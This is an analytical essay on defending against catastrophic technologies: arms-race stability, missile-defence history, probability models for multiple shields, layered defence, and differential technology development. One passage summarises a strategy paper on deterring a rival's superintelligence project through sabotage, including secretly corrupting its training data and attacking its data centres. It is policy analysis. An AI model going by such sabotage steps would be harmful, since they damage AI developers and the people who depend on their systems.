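*Nanotechnology and International Security*, by the physicist Mark Gubrud, distinguishes unstable arms races from unstable crises. An arms race is unstable if getting ahead of a rival brings a significant advantage, and a crisis is unstable if moving first does. Gubrud feared that nanotechnology would make both worse. A country with shelters, interceptors and weapons for disarming its enemy might come to believe that it could win a nuclear war. Its rivals might respond by building hundreds of thousands of warheads. If self-copying machines made the weapons and doubled in number every fifteen minutes, a country that started fifteen minutes after its rival would have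 half as many weapons.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was meant to prevent such a race. It limited missile defences on land and banned those based in space, at sea or on aircraft. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable so that neither would need more missiles to be sure of retaliating. Each could check the other's compliance by satellite, because large radars and interceptor sites are hard to hide. An agreement signed on the same day froze the number of missile launchers, but both countries continued the arms race by fitting more warheads to each missile.

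### Did rivals respond to American missile defence?

Britain provides unusually clear evidence that shields provoke a response. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let the Soviet Union keep a small defence around Moscow, and the British government feared that it could stop the few missiles on Britain's submarines. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a system of decoys and toughened warheads designed solely to get past Moscow's interceptors. It entered service in 1982.

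The effects of the American withdrawal from the treaty are harder to judge. President George W. Bush announced the withdrawal in December 2001, saying that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile states, and it took effect in June 2002. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty to cut their deployed long-range warheads by about two-thirds.

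The day after the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect, Russia abandoned START II, an agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never come into force. In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a gliding warhead called Avangard, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He said Russia had developed them because the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

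Putin was speaking less than three weeks before an election and had reasons to blame Washington, but the weapons' designs partly support his claim. A glider can manoeuvre around interceptors built to hit warheads on a predictable arc, and an underwater drone avoids them. However, the withdrawal did not start Avangard, which grew out of a project that Soviet engineers began in the 1980s in response to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Avangard is therefore good evidence that shields provoke rivals, but weak evidence that keeping the treaty would have stopped Russia from developing it.

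China had more reason to worry, because in 2002 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. An American first strike might have left few enough for the 44 interceptors now deployed against North Korea to stop. China has since fitted some missiles with several warheads and dug about 300 new silos. By American estimates, its arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024.

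The timing suggests that the withdrawal was not the main cause. The rapid growth began almost two decades later, when the number of American interceptors had hardly changed, and China had started developing mobile missiles in the 1980s, before the withdrawal. China also fears precise non-nuclear attacks on its missiles, may want to deter the United States from defending Taiwan, and wants to be a great power. American missile defence probably affected the kinds of weapons that Russia and China built, but both countries would have modernised their arsenals anyway.

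Golden Dome may provoke a stronger response because it is also meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles. In May 2025 Russia and China issued a joint statement calling it deeply destabilising.

### Shields for both sides

Drexler thought engineers could solve the problem with a neutral shield. Its satellites would fire automatically at any mass launch of missiles and would have no means of identifying whose missiles they were. No general would control the shield from day to day. He compared it to a sea or a mountain range, which gives both sides some protection without threatening either.

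Such a shield would remove A's advantage in the earlier example. If A launched a mass attack, its missiles would use up the interceptors, and B's surviving warheads would get through. But A might launch missiles in groups too small to trigger the shield, or use low-flying cruise missiles that the shield's sensors could not detect.

B would also need to be sure that the shield worked as promised. Drexler suggested letting other countries inspect the key designs, parts and production steps. Inspectors could check a satellite before launch, but not once it was in orbit. A hidden command might then make it ignore A's missiles. Engineers could prevent this by making the satellite's program impossible to change from the ground, but then they could not correct a fault either.

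Inspection would also help a rival defeat the shield. Drexler replied that inspectors could learn what a system does without learning how to build it. That would protect manufacturing secrets, but someone designing a decoy only needs to know what the sensors look for.

Reagan proposed sharing the technology within days of his 1983 speech, and he repeated the offer to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously when the United States would not even share equipment for oil wells and dairies. The two men came close to an agreement to eliminate their nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted on confining work on the shield to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused. The agreement failed because of a dispute over a shield that had not yet been built. Gorbachev later dropped his condition for a smaller agreement, the 1987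 treaty that eliminated medium-range land-based missiles.

The Soviet Union could not verify what a future American president would do. It could have inspected the technology after receiving it, but it would have been most vulnerable before then.

Sharing a partial shield might not make anyone safer. If countries A and B could each stop 100 warheads, each might hope to survive by striking first. Drexler compared such a balance to two gunmen with weapons drawn on each other, who are equally powerful until one shoots. Sharing would work much better if the shields were nearly perfect or both countries had already cut their arsenals to a few dozen warheads.

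### Sabotage as a response to a lead in AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the logic of the 1972 treaty to artificial intelligence. They argue that a country close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would threaten its rivals whether or not it could control the system. Losing control would put everyone in danger, while a country that kept control might be able to find its rivals' nuclear submarines or build a missile shield that those rivals could not penetrate.

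If a country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training data, then attack its power and cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the expectation of sabotage will deter countries from trying, and they call this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

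A country could try to protect a data centre by building it deep underground. By one estimate, construction would take three to five times as long as usual, and the project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. An underground data centre cannot attack anyone, but rivals might see it as preparation for dominance, and even a rumour of one could lead them to attack. One proposal is for governments to agree not to build such fortifications, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences.

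The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. A country that relies on retaliation can wait until it is attacked, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds. It must decide on uncertain evidence, without a clear warning such as a missile launch. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training an AI system are hard to predict, which would help to disguise sabotage. But this unpredictability would also make it hard for spies to judge how close a rival was to success, and a government might mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. This is an unstable crisis in Gubrud's sense, because waiting could be disastrous.

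Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing these risks through inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report whether a data centre was following the rules without revealing its secrets. They reject a voluntary pause in AI development partly because nobody could verify it. Yet inspections good enough to show which projects justify sabotage would also make a pause much easier to verify. They would reply that countries will not keep to a pause without the threat of force, and that the threat of sabotage would give them a reason to accept inspections. Until those inspections exist, governments would have to rely largely on their spies when deciding whether to attack each other's data centres.

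## Defending against several threats at once

Joy's opponents proposed a separate shield for each dangerous technology. If a single failure could end civilisation, every shield has to work for as long as its technology exists.

Suppose the world has five shields against five different dangers, and each has a 99% chance of getting through a decade without a fatal failure. Over a century, that gives 50 occasions on which a shield could fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that none happens is

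0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

Five shields that each look excellent therefore give only about a 60% chance of surviving the century, and ten give 37%. For five shields to give a 99% chance, each could fail no more than about once in 5,000 decades.

The weakest shield matters most. Suppose four of the five shields each have a 99.9% chance of holding in each decade and the fifth has a 95% chance. The chance that all five last the century is then about 58%. Making the four stronger shields perfect would raise this only to 60%, but improving the fifth to 99% per decade would raise it to 87%.

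This arithmetic doesn't favour prevention over shields. The 1% covers both the chance that someone attacks and the chance that the attack gets through, so a mediocre shield is enough if nobody attempts the attack. Five bans that each had a 99% chance of holding for a decade would also have a 60% chance of all holding for a century.

### One budget for six threats

Several shields also have to share one budget. In a simple model, a shield that receives x units of money has a probability of e^(−x) of failing when its threat strikes, so each extra unit removes 63% of the remaining chance of failure. A defender who spends 6 units on a single threat leaves a 0.25% chance of failure. If the defender splits the same 6 units evenly among six threats, each shield has a 37% chance of failing. If all six threats strike, the chance that all six shields hold is only about 6%.

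Spending everything on one shield would be worse than splitting the money equally. If one of the six threats then struck at random, it would get through 83% of the time, compared with 37% under the equal split. Because splitting the money weakens each shield, the defender has a reason to spend more in total.

Each shield needs about 7.8 units, or 47 in all, to bring the chance of any failure among the six back down to 0.25%. In general, if one threat needs x units, n threats need about n × (x + ln n), so the total grows only a little faster than the number of threats. A defender who split 60 units equally would leave each shield with a failure probability of about 0.005%. Dilution is therefore a minor problem for a defender with enough units for many good shields, though it is ruinous for one with barely enough for a single shield.

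The model assumes that the shields are equally expensive, that they fail independently and that even a little money buys some protection. Real shields often have large fixed costs, such as the radars in missile defence, so a sixth of the money might buy nothing useful. The model also assumes that money spent on one shield does nothing against the other threats. This makes the problem look harder than it is, because some defences work against several threats.

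### When an attacker chooses

Unlike an accident, an attacker can look for the weakest shield. Suppose the defender with six equal shields gets a seventh unit of money and spends it all on one shield, whose chance of failing drops from 37% to 14%. If the next disaster is an accident, equally likely to involve any of the six technologies, the average chance of failure falls from 37% to 33%. But an attacker who can see the shields and use any of the technologies will avoid the improved one and still succeed 37% of the time. The defender has to spread the money over all six shields to lower the attacker's chance of success, and even then that chance falls only to 31%.

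The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the name "weakest-link" to goods that depend on the smallest contribution. His example was Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on their own land. The sea floods the whole island if the weakest dike breaks. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to his original paper, he writes the rule as

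X = min(x₁, x₂, …, x_I)

Here X is the protection everyone gets, and the x's are the contributions of the I individuals. A "best-shot" good is at the opposite extreme, where only the largest contribution counts. If one country invents a vaccine and shares it, the others don't need to invent their own. Keeping every laboratory in the world from releasing a dangerous germ is closer to a weakest-link good.

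An advantage of weakest-link goods is that people don't gain by leaving the work to others. On Anarchia, a citizen who builds a low dike and relies on the neighbours' dikes gets flooded too. But someone who cares less about floods or finds dikes expensive may still build a low one. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable a weakest-link system is. If participants' costs differ, adding more of them tends to make the system less reliable, because the newcomers may include someone with even higher costs. A shield that needs every country's cooperation has this problem, which richer countries can reduce by paying for the protection of poorer ones.

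The political scientist Robert Powell studied how a government should divide its defence money among many targets. In older models, called Colonel Blotto games, both sides choose at the same time, and their best strategies are usually complicated and partly random. But a government normally has to build its defences before terrorists decide where to strike. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proved that the problem then always has a simple solution that doesn't require the defender to randomise. The defender strengthens the most tempting target until it is no more tempting than the next, then strengthens both together, and continues this way until the money runs out.

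Suppose, in the earlier spending model, that three kinds of attack would kill 8 million, 4 million and 1 million people if they succeeded, and that the defender has 2 units to spend. The best plan spends about 1.35 on the first threat and 0.65 on the second, so that an attack of either kind kills about 2.1 million people on average. It spends nothing on the third, because even an unopposed attack would kill only 1 million. If the defender moved half a unit from the second shield to the first, the attacker would choose the second kind of attack, and the average death toll would rise to 3.4 million. If any successful attack would end civilisation, all the attacks are equally bad, so the best plan makes every shield equally likely to hold, even if some cost much more than others.

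Attackers can't always switch to a different technology when a shield blocks their first choice. A cult with two microbiologists can't easily start building hostile AI, and some groups would avoid a contagious weapon that might kill their own people. Switching can also be a success for the defender. If a shield against a world-ending virus leads a group to use a bomb instead, people will die but civilisation will survive. Switching undermines a set of shields only when the same attacker could use several similarly destructive technologies.

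A stronger defence can also change how hard the attacker tries. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, found that an attacker may put in more effort to make up for the lower chance of success, or less effort because attacking has become less worthwhile. If the attacker tries harder, part of the money spent on the shield is wasted.

### Planning for accidents

None of this applies to accidents, which don't adapt to defences. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared the best ways to divide a limited budget against chance and against an adversary. The defender should concentrate money on the sites where it has the greatest effect when facing chance, but spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites when facing an adversary. Neither plan matches the common practice of funding sites in proportion to their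 importance.

The advice to concentrate spending depends on the assumption that each dollar spent at a site does as much good as the one before. In the model with six equal threats, each dollar does less good than the one before, so an equal split is best even against accidents. But if the split is uneven, the extra money spent on the strongest shields still gives some protection against accidents, whereas an attacker can make it worthless.

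Most of the dangers in Joy's essay could arise by accident or on purpose. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) treats such mixed threats as a separate case, with bioterrorism and natural epidemics as the example. A hospital that can isolate infectious patients is useful in both, so the money isn't wasted if there is never a bioterrorist attack.

### Several emergencies at once

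Some defences can move to wherever they are needed. Suppose the six units in the earlier model go to a team of emergency workers instead of six fixed shields. If the six threats strike years apart, the whole team can respond to each one. Each response then has a 0.25% chance of failing, and the chance of surviving all six threats is 98.5%. The team must split up if all six strike in the same month, and the chance falls back to 6%.

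If six crises began at random times during a century and each lasted two years, there would be about a 47% chance that at least two would overlap. An attacker could also create an overlap by waiting for one crisis before starting another, or by starting several at once.

Turchin, Green and Denkenberger, in *Artificial Multipandemic as the Most Plausible and Dangerous Global Catastrophic Risk*, consider many engineered pandemics at the same time. They argue that a single pandemic is unlikely to cause extinction, since even a very bad one would probably spare half of humanity. Their model assumes that each pandemic kills a fraction P of the people still alive, where P is the share it infects multiplied by the share of those it kills. A virus that infects 70% of people and kills 70% of those it infects has a P of 49%. After M pandemics, the number of survivors out of a population N is

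S = N × (1 − P)^M

With 10 billion people and a P of 50%, 20 pandemics would leave about 10,000 survivors scattered across the world, and Turchin and colleagues think humanity might not recover from that. About 33 pandemics would leave one person. Turchin and colleagues estimate that the 1918 influenza killed around 1% of the world's population. A hundred pandemics that deadly would leave more than 3.6 billion people alive, but a thousand would leave only about 400,000.

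The model's main weakness is the assumption that a person's chances of surviving each pandemic are independent. In reality, people who escape one pandemic because they live on a remote island or a submarine would probably escape the others too. If just one person in 10,000 were out of reach of all the germs, a million people would survive 30 pandemics, whereas the formula gives nine. The model could err in either direction. It leaves out the extra deaths among people who catch two diseases at once, which is why Turchin and colleagues call it a best case, but it also leaves out the people whose isolation would protect them from every pandemic.

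They acknowledge other limits. A virus that kills quickly has less time to spread. Two viruses that spread by the same route compete for the same hosts, and there are only about ten main routes, although they believe this still leaves room for 20 to 40 distinct pandemics. They also compared biotechnology with the history of computer viruses and suggested that a multiple pandemic could happen as early as 2025, but warned that this was not a prediction. None happened that year, and computer viruses have multiplied into the millions without disabling all computers.

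Their argument about emergency response is more convincing than their arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on there being 30 pandemics. After a delay of about half a year, health organisations stopped the Ebola epidemic in West Africa by sending their best people and equipment to where it began. They could not have done this if several unfamiliar diseases had broken out on different continents at the same time. Doctors would also have had trouble telling which disease a patient had. Two or three outbreaks might be enough to overwhelm a system that could have stopped any one of them.

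One disaster can also disable the defences against a different kind of disaster. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened in 1977, when two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to Tenerife, and the congestion kept controllers from using separate routes for taxiing aircraft.

### Threats nobody has foreseen

Nobody can build a specific shield against an unknown danger. If there is a probability q that something unforeseen will destroy civilisation this century, even perfect shields against every known threat can't raise the chance of survival above 1 − q, which is 95% if q is 5%.

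*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways people could unknowingly cause human extinction. A few people may do something new, such as using an unprecedented technology, without realising that it is dangerous. Or a great many people may do something harmful for years before anyone notices. This has happened with harms that came nowhere near causing extinction. Builders used asbestos widely before doctors knew that it caused disease, and people burned fossil fuels on a large scale for many decades before they understood the effect on the climate.

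Joy could use this as an argument for relinquishment, since a society that doesn't develop a technology avoids its unknown dangers as well as its known ones. But he proposed giving up only the most dangerous technologies, and nobody can choose a technology to give up because of a danger they haven't foreseen. Giving up a technology may also mean giving up a defence against another threat. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend regular searches for new risks, along with cautious habits in any organisation whose work could plausibly be dangerous. These measures can reveal some unforeseen threats in time for someone to prepare.

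### Defences that work against many threats

Some defences work whatever the threat is. In the spending model, suppose a shared defence is a quarter as effective against each of the six threats as a specialised shield of the same price. If the defender spends all 6 units on it, each threat gets through about 22% of the time, compared with 37% if the defender splits them evenly among six specialised shields. With six threats, a shared defence is the better buy whenever it is more than a sixth as effective against each threat as a specialised shield, and that threshold falls as the number of threats rises.

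Powell also analysed spending on border defence, intelligence and counterterrorism operations, which protect every target at once if they succeed. *Ecology of Terror Defense* compares the capacity of terrorist groups to a stock of pollution. A government can reduce the flow of new capacity, for example by disrupting recruitment, and can remove some of what has built up. This kind of spending avoids displacement because a group that no longer exists can't switch to another weapon, but it doesn't reduce the risk of accidents.

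The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) takes a similar approach to a wider range of dangers. It identifies ten hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe, and adds climate change and artificial intelligence as processes that could create or worsen other hazards. The worst hazards share features, such as harming several systems at once and bypassing established emergency plans. Governments can prepare for those features without knowing which hazard will occur.

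Shared defences work best within one family of threats. Cleaner indoor air would help against many airborne diseases, including undiscovered ones, but would do nothing against hostile software. Few measures help against all of an engineered virus, a replicator and a hostile AI. Those that do, such as food stockpiles, reliable communications and a working government, mostly help people cope with the damage after a shield has failed.

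### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence that a danger has to get through before it can cause extinction. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. Most of the shields in Joy's argument belong to the response layer. The probability that a particular danger causes extinction is

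p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has started, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. (This e is not the mathematical constant in the spending model.)

Suppose each of the six weak shields fails 37% of the time, but prevention stops nine out of ten attempts and humanity recovers from nine out of ten global catastrophes. By the formula, each threat then has about a 0.4% chance of causing extinction, and the chance of surviving all six rises from 6% to 98%.

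Since the formula multiplies the three probabilities, halving any one of them halves the risk. A defender should therefore look for the layer whose failure rate is cheapest to halve. A large asteroid that hits the Earth is almost certain to cause a global catastrophe, and little can be done after the impact to prevent it, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food. For most dangers, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three layers, because the first improvements to a layer are usually the cheapest. That advice applies only if the budget is large enough to use up the cheap improvements in one layer. If every halving cost the same, as in the spending model, a given sum would reduce the risk equally however the defender divided it among the layers.

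The probability g applies only to attacks that have already got past prevention. Police are more likely to catch careless groups, so the groups that remain are probably better at defeating a shield too. Someone who estimated g by testing the shield against average attackers would therefore underestimate the risk.

Of the three layers, resilience most directly weakens the premise that one failure may be final, but it works better against some dangers than others. A disease that people carry with them may never reach isolated communities, and some people already live in isolation or spend months on submarines. For that reason, the researcher Nick Beckstead has argued that building more shelters would add only a little. A replicator that spread everywhere could reach those communities as well, and a hostile AI might look for the survivors. Against such dangers, e may be close to 1, and the other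 two layers have to provide nearly all the protection. Survival also isn't enough if the few thousand people left never rebuild civilisation.

### When defences fail together

A common-mode failure weakens layered defences against a single threat, as in missile defence. Its effect on shields against different threats is less obvious. Suppose each shield fails 10% of the time and every threat strikes.

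| | Failures are independent | One cause makes both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers against one threat: chance that it gets through | 1% | 10% |
| Two shields against different threats: chance that at least one threat gets through | 19% | 10% |

A defender with shields against different threats needs all of them to work, so it helps if they fail on the same occasions, because there are then fewer occasions on which anything fails. If the five shields at the start of this section always failed together, the probability that they would all last the century would be 90% instead of 60%. Layers against the same threat should instead fail on different occasions, since the defender needs only one of them to work.

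This is not a good reason to link shields, because the comparison holds each shield's failure rate fixed and linking them usually raises it. If all five depended on the same computer network, a hacker who could not defeat any of them separately might shut them all down. Failing together also makes each disaster worse. Humanity might recover from one failed shield but not from five in the same year, so linking them helps only if humanity could not recover from even one failure.

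When failures are rare, independence is already close to the worst case. If five shields each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 4.9% when the failures are independent, and it can't exceed 5% however the failures are connected. Hidden connections could therefore barely lower the 60% figure, provided that 99% is the right figure for each shield in every decade.

### Is success in every domain too much to ask?

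In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher make a modern version of Joy's argument. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt the development of dangerous AI. They consider a future in which advanced AI spreads to many people, including terrorists, and the world relies on defensive technologies to limit the harm. The defences would have to be effective in all relevant domains, which they call "a very strong requirement". Where defences fail, threats of retaliation wouldn't deter a suicidal terrorist. They expect some technologies, such as biological weapons, to be much easier to use than to defend against, although they concede that the strategy might avoid some risks.

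The arithmetic supports the critics if shields are the only protection. Suppose there is one serious attempt per century in each of five domains. For a 90% chance that none succeeds in a century, each shield has to work about 98% of the time. American missile defence has not reached that rate even in favourable tests.

But if prevention stops nine out of ten attempts and humanity recovers from half of the disasters that follow, a shield that works only about 58% of the time is enough for the same 90% chance of avoiding a final catastrophe. Nuclear weapons are an example of how other measures can make up for a poor shield. Deterrence has helped restrain governments, and the difficulty of getting uranium or plutonium has helped keep the weapons away from terrorists. Humanity therefore has to succeed in every domain, but it doesn't have to rely on shields alone.

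Barnett and Scher could reply that cheap, powerful AI would produce many more attempts. With ten attempts per century in each domain, the shields would have to work about 96% of the time, even with the same help from prevention and recovery. Prevention might also stop a smaller share of attempts if AI could replace the experts and equipment that attackers now struggle to obtain. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that stronger controls on the supply of dangerous materials and equipment would make the defensive strategy more viable, but they expect such controls to need much more government involvement.

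Their own proposal, a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, would also fail if one capable country or company secretly continued. Even with a halt, the world would still need defences against the biological and nuclear weapons that people can already make, though those defences would be easier to build if the halt kept the number of attackers small.

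## Whether defence can arrive first

Joy's first premise was that nobody could build a good enough shield in time. He expected that by about 2020 there would be machines that could build almost anything. They still don't exist, so defenders have had longer than he allowed. But Drexler had admitted that dangerous replicators would be possible before the shield against them. Whether other technologies would also become dangerous before a defence was ready depends on how hard they are to defend against and who gets new tools first.

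### When more spending helps the defender

The offence-defence balance is how much easier or harder it is to do harm with a technology than to prevent that harm. The idea comes from the study of war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, the political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 billion of forces to defeat $1 billion of defences, the balance is 3 to 1 and the defender has the advantage. Glaser and Kaufmann were answering critics who said that scholars had no agreed definition of the balance or way to measure it.

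A single ratio can also mislead, because the balance may change as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the example of a border wall. Half a wall achieves little because the attacker goes round it, but a complete wall may keep the attacker out. Doubling both sides' budgets can therefore help the defender. France had not extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army went round it.

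Their clearest example of a balance that turns towards defence is the search for flaws in software. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D of them, each searching at random. The number of flaws the attacker can use is, on average,

S = A × (N − D) / N

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can use nine. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25. The number falls back to nine if each finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

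Missile defence doesn't follow the pattern. In the earlier example with four interceptors for each missile, one missile in sixteen gets through. If both sides expand in proportion, that share stays the same, so more missiles get through.

| Flaws found by each side, or missiles fired | Flaws the attacker can use | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 25 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 9 | 5.6 |
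| 100 | 0 | 6.3 |

A defender may be able to fix every flaw an attacker could use, but getting the same protection against missiles would mean filling the sky around the target with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might provide that protection against a swarm of attacking drones, since drones can hover, coordinate their movements and attack one enemy after another, but they consider this far from certain.

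The same question applies to germs, which were left for later work. Doctors could never prepare a separate vaccine for every virus someone might design, but a virus can enter the body in only a few ways.

The software model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. The defender wins in the long run only by finding flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both sides use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

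The middle of the table matters most for Joy's argument. A technology may favour defence in the end and still pass through a period in which every improvement helps attackers more than defenders. How bad that period is depends on who improves first. An attacker who has found 50 flaws can use 45 of them if the defender has found only 10, but only five if the defender has already found 90.

The balance depends on how a technology is used as well as on the technology itself. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that one AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They think attackers often have the easier task, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. That fairly describes the early part of the software example, but it stops being true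 once the defender has found nearly all the weaknesses.

### Differential technological development

If the order of discovery matters, people might try to change it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this strategy "differential technological development", according to Nielsen (2024). In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. With nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. With biotechnology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, drugs, sensors and protective gear, and the longest possible delay to biological weapons.

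Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea for governments, companies and charities that fund research. It proposes delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and giving priority to three kinds that reduce it. Anders Sandberg, one of the team, explains the three kinds in a separate chapter (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*).

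- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. An example is the electronic lock that keeps anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the thing that causes it. A shield is a technology of this kind.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

Timing can matter even if people eventually invent everything. Sandberg suggests that if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. Locks on nuclear weapons are a protection that came late. American officers resented them, the armed forces were slow to install them properly, and the codes may have been set to all zeros.

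Sandbrink and colleagues say that the strategy requires foreseeing what a technology will do and speeding up or delaying its arrival, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible. A revised version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the argument under a new name.

Their main example is clean energy. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. Ten doublings cut the price by 89%, so every government that subsidised panels while they were expensive helped to make them cheap sooner. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme also sped up technology, probably by a decade or more, but Sandberg considers them bad models. Each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget, and the government was willing to pay because it was competing with an enemy.

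Speeding up protection is usually easier than slowing down danger, because it needs less agreement. Suppose 20 laboratories could each develop a harmful technology, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas named this problem the "unilateralist's curse". But the same arithmetic can help defence. If 20 charities each have a 5% chance of funding a useful defence, there is also a 64% chance that at least one will. However, one charity's grant may only pay for a prototype, while one laboratory's mistake could cause a disaster. *Thinking Out Loud* quotes a passage in which Sandbrink and colleagues accept that delay is difficult when no small group leads a field.

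### Can anyone tell which technologies protect?

The mathematician John von Neumann raised the most basic objection in 1955, when he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the ...". He noted that even military secrecy kept them apart for perhaps only five years. The economist Matt Clancy quotes him in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), a study of whether faster science is good for humanity. Clancy replies that five years could be very valuable if advanced AI is about to transform society, since defenders may have much better tools by then.

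In some fields, building the defence requires the dangerous technology itself. Drexler's shield needed assemblers, so slowing assemblers would have delayed the shield too. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* listed this problem among the essay's arguments against steering technology. The others were that people can't predict which technologies will do harm, and that those doing the steering have motives besides improving the world. The commenter thought these arguments too weak to justify developing technology as fast as possible.

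Von Neumann's objection is strongest against steering basic science, since nobody knows where a new principle will lead. It is much weaker against steering finished products such as air filters, which can't infect anyone. For the harder cases, *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether engineers could make technologies that operate only when someone is using them for defence. Drexler's neutral missile shield was an early attempt at this.

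Even when dangerous technologies are separate from benign ones, people have been bad at telling which is which. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book in designing a stealth bomber.

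Sandberg, who tells both stories, replies that unreliable forecasts are not always wrong. He thinks people can foresee a danger best in three situations:

- The danger follows from what defines the technology. Physicists knew that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones long before anyone built a bomb.
- The technology improves steadily. The falling cost of reading DNA shows well in advance that people will struggle to keep their genomes private.
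- The technology spreads slowly enough for people to see the harm and respond, as they did with cars.

He also observes that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree about what would make it safer. His replies work for narrow tools with direct effects but, as he acknowledges, help much less with general-purpose technologies such as AI.

The best current example of defence arriving first is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a powerful enough quantum computer could break the most widely used kinds of encryption. Because the threat follows from the mathematics, they could design replacements without such a machine to test them on. The United States published its first standards for the new methods in August 2024, when no quantum computer came close to breaking the old ones. But even this defence may be late. Spies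 can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a powerful enough quantum computer exists, so anything that must stay secret for 20 years needs protection well before then.

### Would faster science favour defence?

If speeding up all of science favoured defenders, nobody would have to tell protective research from dangerous research. Clancy suggests in an appendix that it might, because new technologies are expensive at first and need large teams. Most people don't want to cause mass death, so those who do have to work in small groups and can't recruit openly. Defenders can therefore use newer technology than attackers. The project to build the atomic bomb employed about one in every thousand American workers at its peak, and no terrorist group has ever built one.

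In his model, the stock of scientific knowledge grows by a fraction g each year. A share s of the capabilities that come from it are defensive and a share o are offensive. Large organisations can use new capabilities at once, but small groups have to wait T years. If A₀ is the stock in year 0, the numbers available to large and small groups in year t are

A = (1+g)^t × A₀

a = (1+g)^(t−T) × A₀

Only small groups attack, so the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities in use is

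sA / oa = (s/o) × (1+g)^T

The growth before year t − T cancels out, leaving only the growth that attackers don't yet have. If g is 2% and T is 20 years, the factor is 1.02^20, or about 1.49. Defenders then have 49% more capabilities for each offensive one than they would if everyone got new technology at the same time. If science grew by 3% a year, the factor would be 1.81. Clancy doesn't give a value for T. The 20 years used here is his estimate of the usual gap between a scientific discovery and the technology based on it, so the wait for small groups might be quite different.

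He then supposes that AI gives small groups a fraction x of the capabilities that only large organisations would normally have. Attackers now have a + x(A − a), and the ratio becomes

(s/o) / [x + (1−x)/(1+g)^T]

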